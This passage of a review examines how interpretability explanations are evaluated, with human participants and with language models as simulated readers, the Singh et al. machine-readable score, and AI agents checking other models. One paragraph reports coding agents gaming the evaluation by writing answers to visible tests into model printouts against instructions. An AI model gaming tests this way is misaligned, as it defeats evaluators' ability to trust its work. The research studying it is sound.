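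Participants often differ from the people who will use the model. Arvan and colleagues note that about 90% of studies of code comprehension included students. Experienced programmers jump to the parts of a program that matter, while beginners tend to read from top to bottom, so a layout that helps one group may not help the other. Online workers bring a different problem, since those paid per task earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Lage and colleagues found that people rated the faster tasks as easier to use, and suggest that this incentive may be part of the reason.

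Explanations can also score well by persuading people. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. Researchers copy the methods that get the best results in published tests, so the field could come to favor pleasing explanations without anyone intending it. Herman suggests building explanations in two steps. A researcher might first fit the most faithful decision tree possible, perhaps 40 levels deep, and then cut it to 10 levels for readers. The researcher then knows how much accuracy was lost in the cut.

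Scoring people's predictions against the model's real outputs can help expose a false explanation, but only on the inputs tested. Suppose people believe a false explanation that the 20-input rule "copies input 3". On random inputs they score 87.5%. Balancing the test so that half the correct answers are 1 and half are 0 raises their score to 90%, because the explanation is always right when the output is 0. To expose the error, the researcher has to include many cases with input 1 on and inputs 2 and 3 off, where people who trust the explanation will be confident and wrong every time.

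## Using language models as test readers

A language model can take most of these tests in place of people, at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers use language models this way for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some want to estimate how people would do, and use the language model as a substitute. Others expect AI systems to read the model under study in practice, so the language model is the intended reader.

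Suppose a language model answers 95% of the questions about a printed formula correctly, and people answer 60% correctly. As an estimate of how well people do, the model's score is far too high. For someone building tools for AI systems, though, 95% is a good score and the 60% doesn't matter.

### Models written for a machine

Singh and colleagues designed their interpretability score for machine readers. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and choose their own next steps, do a growing share of data analysis, but most tools for inspecting models still produce output for people, often as charts.

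Each of the 200 tests follows the same steps. Here is one for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small:

1. Generate artificial data from a known formula, in this case y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise. A third input, x₂, has no effect.
2. Fit the model to the data.
3. Print the fitted model as text: y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
4. Give this text to a language model, GPT-4o, and ask what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0.
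5. Compare the reply with the correct answer, 5.97, allow for a small error, and record a pass or a fail.

Other test questions cover which input matters most, how the output changes when an input changes, or which input value would give a certain output. GPT-4o failed a question of this last kind about ridge regression, which required solving the equation for an input, although the printout contained everything it needed. A decision tree makes such questions easier because its printout shows each possible output at the end of a branch.

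The coding agents that redesigned the models could see 43 of the tests. Each score below is the share of the other 157 tests that a model passed. Singh and colleagues ranked 483 models by their error on each of 65 datasets. A model's prediction rank is its average position across the datasets, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Interpretability score | Prediction rank |
|---|---|---|
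| TabPFN | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Small decision tree (8 end points) | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| HingeGAM (evolved) | 0.78 | 0.49 |

HingeEBM predicts almost as well as TabPFN and scores four times as high. Singh and colleagues tested whether such models are useful by giving ten of them to four AI agents working on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an expert's analysis. GPT-4o compared the agents' work with the experts' and graded it out of 10.

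| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Using the same wording to point the agents to an existing package of interpretable models changed the marks by only a few per cent, so the prompt's wording can't explain the gains. Readability may not explain all of the gains either, because the evolved models also predict better than most readable ones. A language model assigned the marks, and it may give higher marks to a certain style of answer.

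### What the printout leaves out

At least four of the ten models print a simpler formula than the one they use to predict. Singh and colleagues show this for HingeEBM with data in which x₂ adds 1.5 per unit above zero but only 0.3 per unit below it. The printout gives x₂ a single slope of 1.54 and mislabels the model "Ridge Regression". If x₂ is −1 and the other inputs are 0, a reader of the printout will predict −1.65, while the formula behind the data gives −0.3. HingeEBM has a second component that corrects for the change in slope, which the printout omits.

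The printout therefore explains HingeEBM, but not very faithfully. The tests can miss this for two reasons. Singh and colleagues measured predictive performance on real datasets but interpretability on artificial data, where the hidden component may have little effect. They also marked some answers against the formula that generated the data instead of the fitted model, so a printout that describes the data well can pass even if the model does something else.

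The coding agents sometimes cheated more openly by writing answers to the 43 visible tests into an evolved model's printout, despite being instructed not to. The models with these answers did much worse on the held-out tests. Among the remaining models, scores on the visible and held-out tests correlated at 0.65.

The choice of grader affects the scores more than the ranking. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scores for 41 models correlated with the old ones at 0.83 and 0.85. But when the printout lacked the necessary information, GPT-5.4 tended not to answer, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. Scores fell from 0.53 to 0.15 for gradient-boosted trees, a standard method, and to about zero for TabPFN. A minimum score of 0.5 would therefore mean little unless the grader was also specified.

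The grader, GPT-4o, also had to do its arithmetic without running code. Across all models, it passed 90% of the simplest prediction tests but only 24% of those with twelve active inputs. An agent that can run code, like those in the BLADE experiment, could copy the printed formula into Python and pass both kinds of test. The score therefore penalises long formulas more than its intended readers would.

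### Answering without the explanation

Another problem with using a language model in place of people is that it may not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this with programs that sort texts into classes, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by whether they are positive. A language model, called the simulator, had to predict each program's output. The researchers balanced the tests so that each program was right on half the texts and wrong on the rest.

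The program misclassifies half the texts in such a test, so a simulator that ignores the program and always gives the true class scores 0.5. Simulators that saw only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that scores 0.7 matches the program on 70 of 100 texts, including at least 20 of the 50 that the program got wrong. The simulators therefore made many of the same mistakes as the program without being told anything about it.

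Explanations added little to this. For one set of biographies, one method described the program's concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", and another with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling the simulator explicitly to imitate the program generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, probably because the simulator could not solve the task as easily without them.

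One remedy is to replace the class names with Class_0, Class_1 and so on, so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations what each class means. The researchers got around this with an explanation that names the predicted class. For an output of Class_0, it gives the concept "surgeon", and the simulator can sort the biographies itself. This explanation beat every real method they tested, even though it contains nothing about how the program works.

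They recommend the following controls:

- Include more of the program's errors, since these are where predicting the program differs from solving the task.
- Test an explanation that only leaks the class names, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable scores, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
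- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may use explanations better. They may also need explanations less, because they are better at the task without them.

### How closely machine readers match people

The most direct comparison gives people and language models the same questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by only two percentage points. Explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised language models' accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. A researcher who tested only language models would have concluded that the explanations work well. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the language models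 could decline to guess, so an explanation could raise their score just by getting them to answer. On the questions that people also answered, a language model gave the same yes or no as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Machine readers also differ from one another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test with five simulators of varying strength. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and the strong simulators could already predict well without them.

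Ranking several kinds of explanation may be easier than measuring how much each one helps. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compares this to thermometers that read too high but still put temperatures in the right order if their errors are similar. Kenny and colleagues repeated adapted versions of five human studies with 14 language models and scored how well the models' rankings matched the human ones, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.61 overall and −0.5 on the study in which readers tried to improve a model.

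These figures are less impressive than they look. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three things scores at least 0.5 half the time. The human rankings can be uncertain too. In one study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% after three kinds of teaching, but Kenny and colleagues treated that order as fixed. They recommend using language models to shortlist explanations before testing them on people, not to replace those tests.

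Earlier evidence from outside their benchmark is similar. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, reproduced most of the conclusions of one study of explanations with seven language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews the wider practice of simulating participants. In one comparison with 156 studies, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but other comparisons found that they exaggerate the size of effects. Exaggerating effects doesn't change a ranking, but it makes a useless explanation look useful. Tests of explanations also contain many small changes in wording that alter the meaning, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models do not react to such changes as people do.

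The length of a concept's shortest formula predicts how hard the concept is for language models as well as for people. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) ran a version of Feldman's experiment on language models. They invented a word, "bnik", gave the models 20 examples of amounts that did or did not count as bnik, and asked about a new case. As the shortest formula grew from one operator to five, one small model's accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, and the largest model's fell from 90% to 74%. This doesn't show that models and people find the same individual concepts hard.

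With program code, how closely a model's difficulties match people's depends on the type of model. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, used 20 short programs whose outputs 50 students had tried to predict, including versions rewritten to be confusing. Small models trained to reason tended to have trouble with the same programs as the students, but models trained only to follow instructions or write code did not. Misleading variable names lowered the best model's accuracy from 64% to 52%. The most experienced students did better with the misleading names, at 56% compared with 40%, perhaps because they stopped relying on names. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, recorded programmers' brain activity and found signs of confusion at the places where a language model gave the code the lowest probability.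 A researcher could use such a model to choose which lines to test on people.

### Whether a machine reader is enough

Singh and colleagues' score depends on a language model reader rather than a human one, so it is neither human-relative nor absolute. Using the same grader each time makes the score repeatable, much as fixing the reference machine does for Kolmogorov complexity. But the invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can differ between two reference machines, and nothing similar limits how much the score can differ between two graders.

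The case for accepting such a score is that people will not read most models. If an AI system inspects a model, runs the tests and raises the alarm, the model has to be clear to that system. Human readers are also too slow for some of the work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, point out that software can now find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, but explaining what those parts do still takes people a lot of work. They had AI agents explain the parts of 84 small networks whose workings were known in advance. The best agents assigned 79% of the parts to the correct role, out of five options, and correctly described the overall task of 83% of the networks.

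The agents were usually good at forming hypotheses and worse at testing them. Some planned incomplete tests, and with GPT-5.4 only 52% of the attempts to run code succeeded. Barez and colleagues report that current specialized tools for looking inside networks, such as models trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity, give such agents no clear gains.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide whether to believe the AI system that does the checking. A second AI system can check the first, but it raises the same problem. At some point people must rely on evidence they can judge themselves. Khan and colleagues did this on a small scale. Two language models marked the agents' descriptions, and two people marked a sample to check the language models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the language models agreed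 with the people at 0.76 for individual parts and 0.80 for whole networks.

People can judge a checker without understanding everything it reads. They can hide known faults in models and count how many the checker finds, just as Khan and colleagues used networks with known workings. But this only tests for faults like the hidden ones, and a checker may miss faults it shares with the model. For example, the simulators that reproduced so many of the text-sorting programs' mistakes would have been poor at noticing them.

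How much people have to trust an AI system that checks a model depends on what the system reports. Suppose it examines a lender's model and reports that the model treats men and women differently. It can support this with two applications that are identical except for sex, and anyone can submit both and compare the decisions. A machine reader is enough here, because a person can confirm the finding without understanding the model. If the system instead reports that the model has no such fault, there is usually no example to check. Unless the system can supply a proof, people have to rely on its record on earlier models, and a machine's high score for reading the lender's model does not measure how good that record is.
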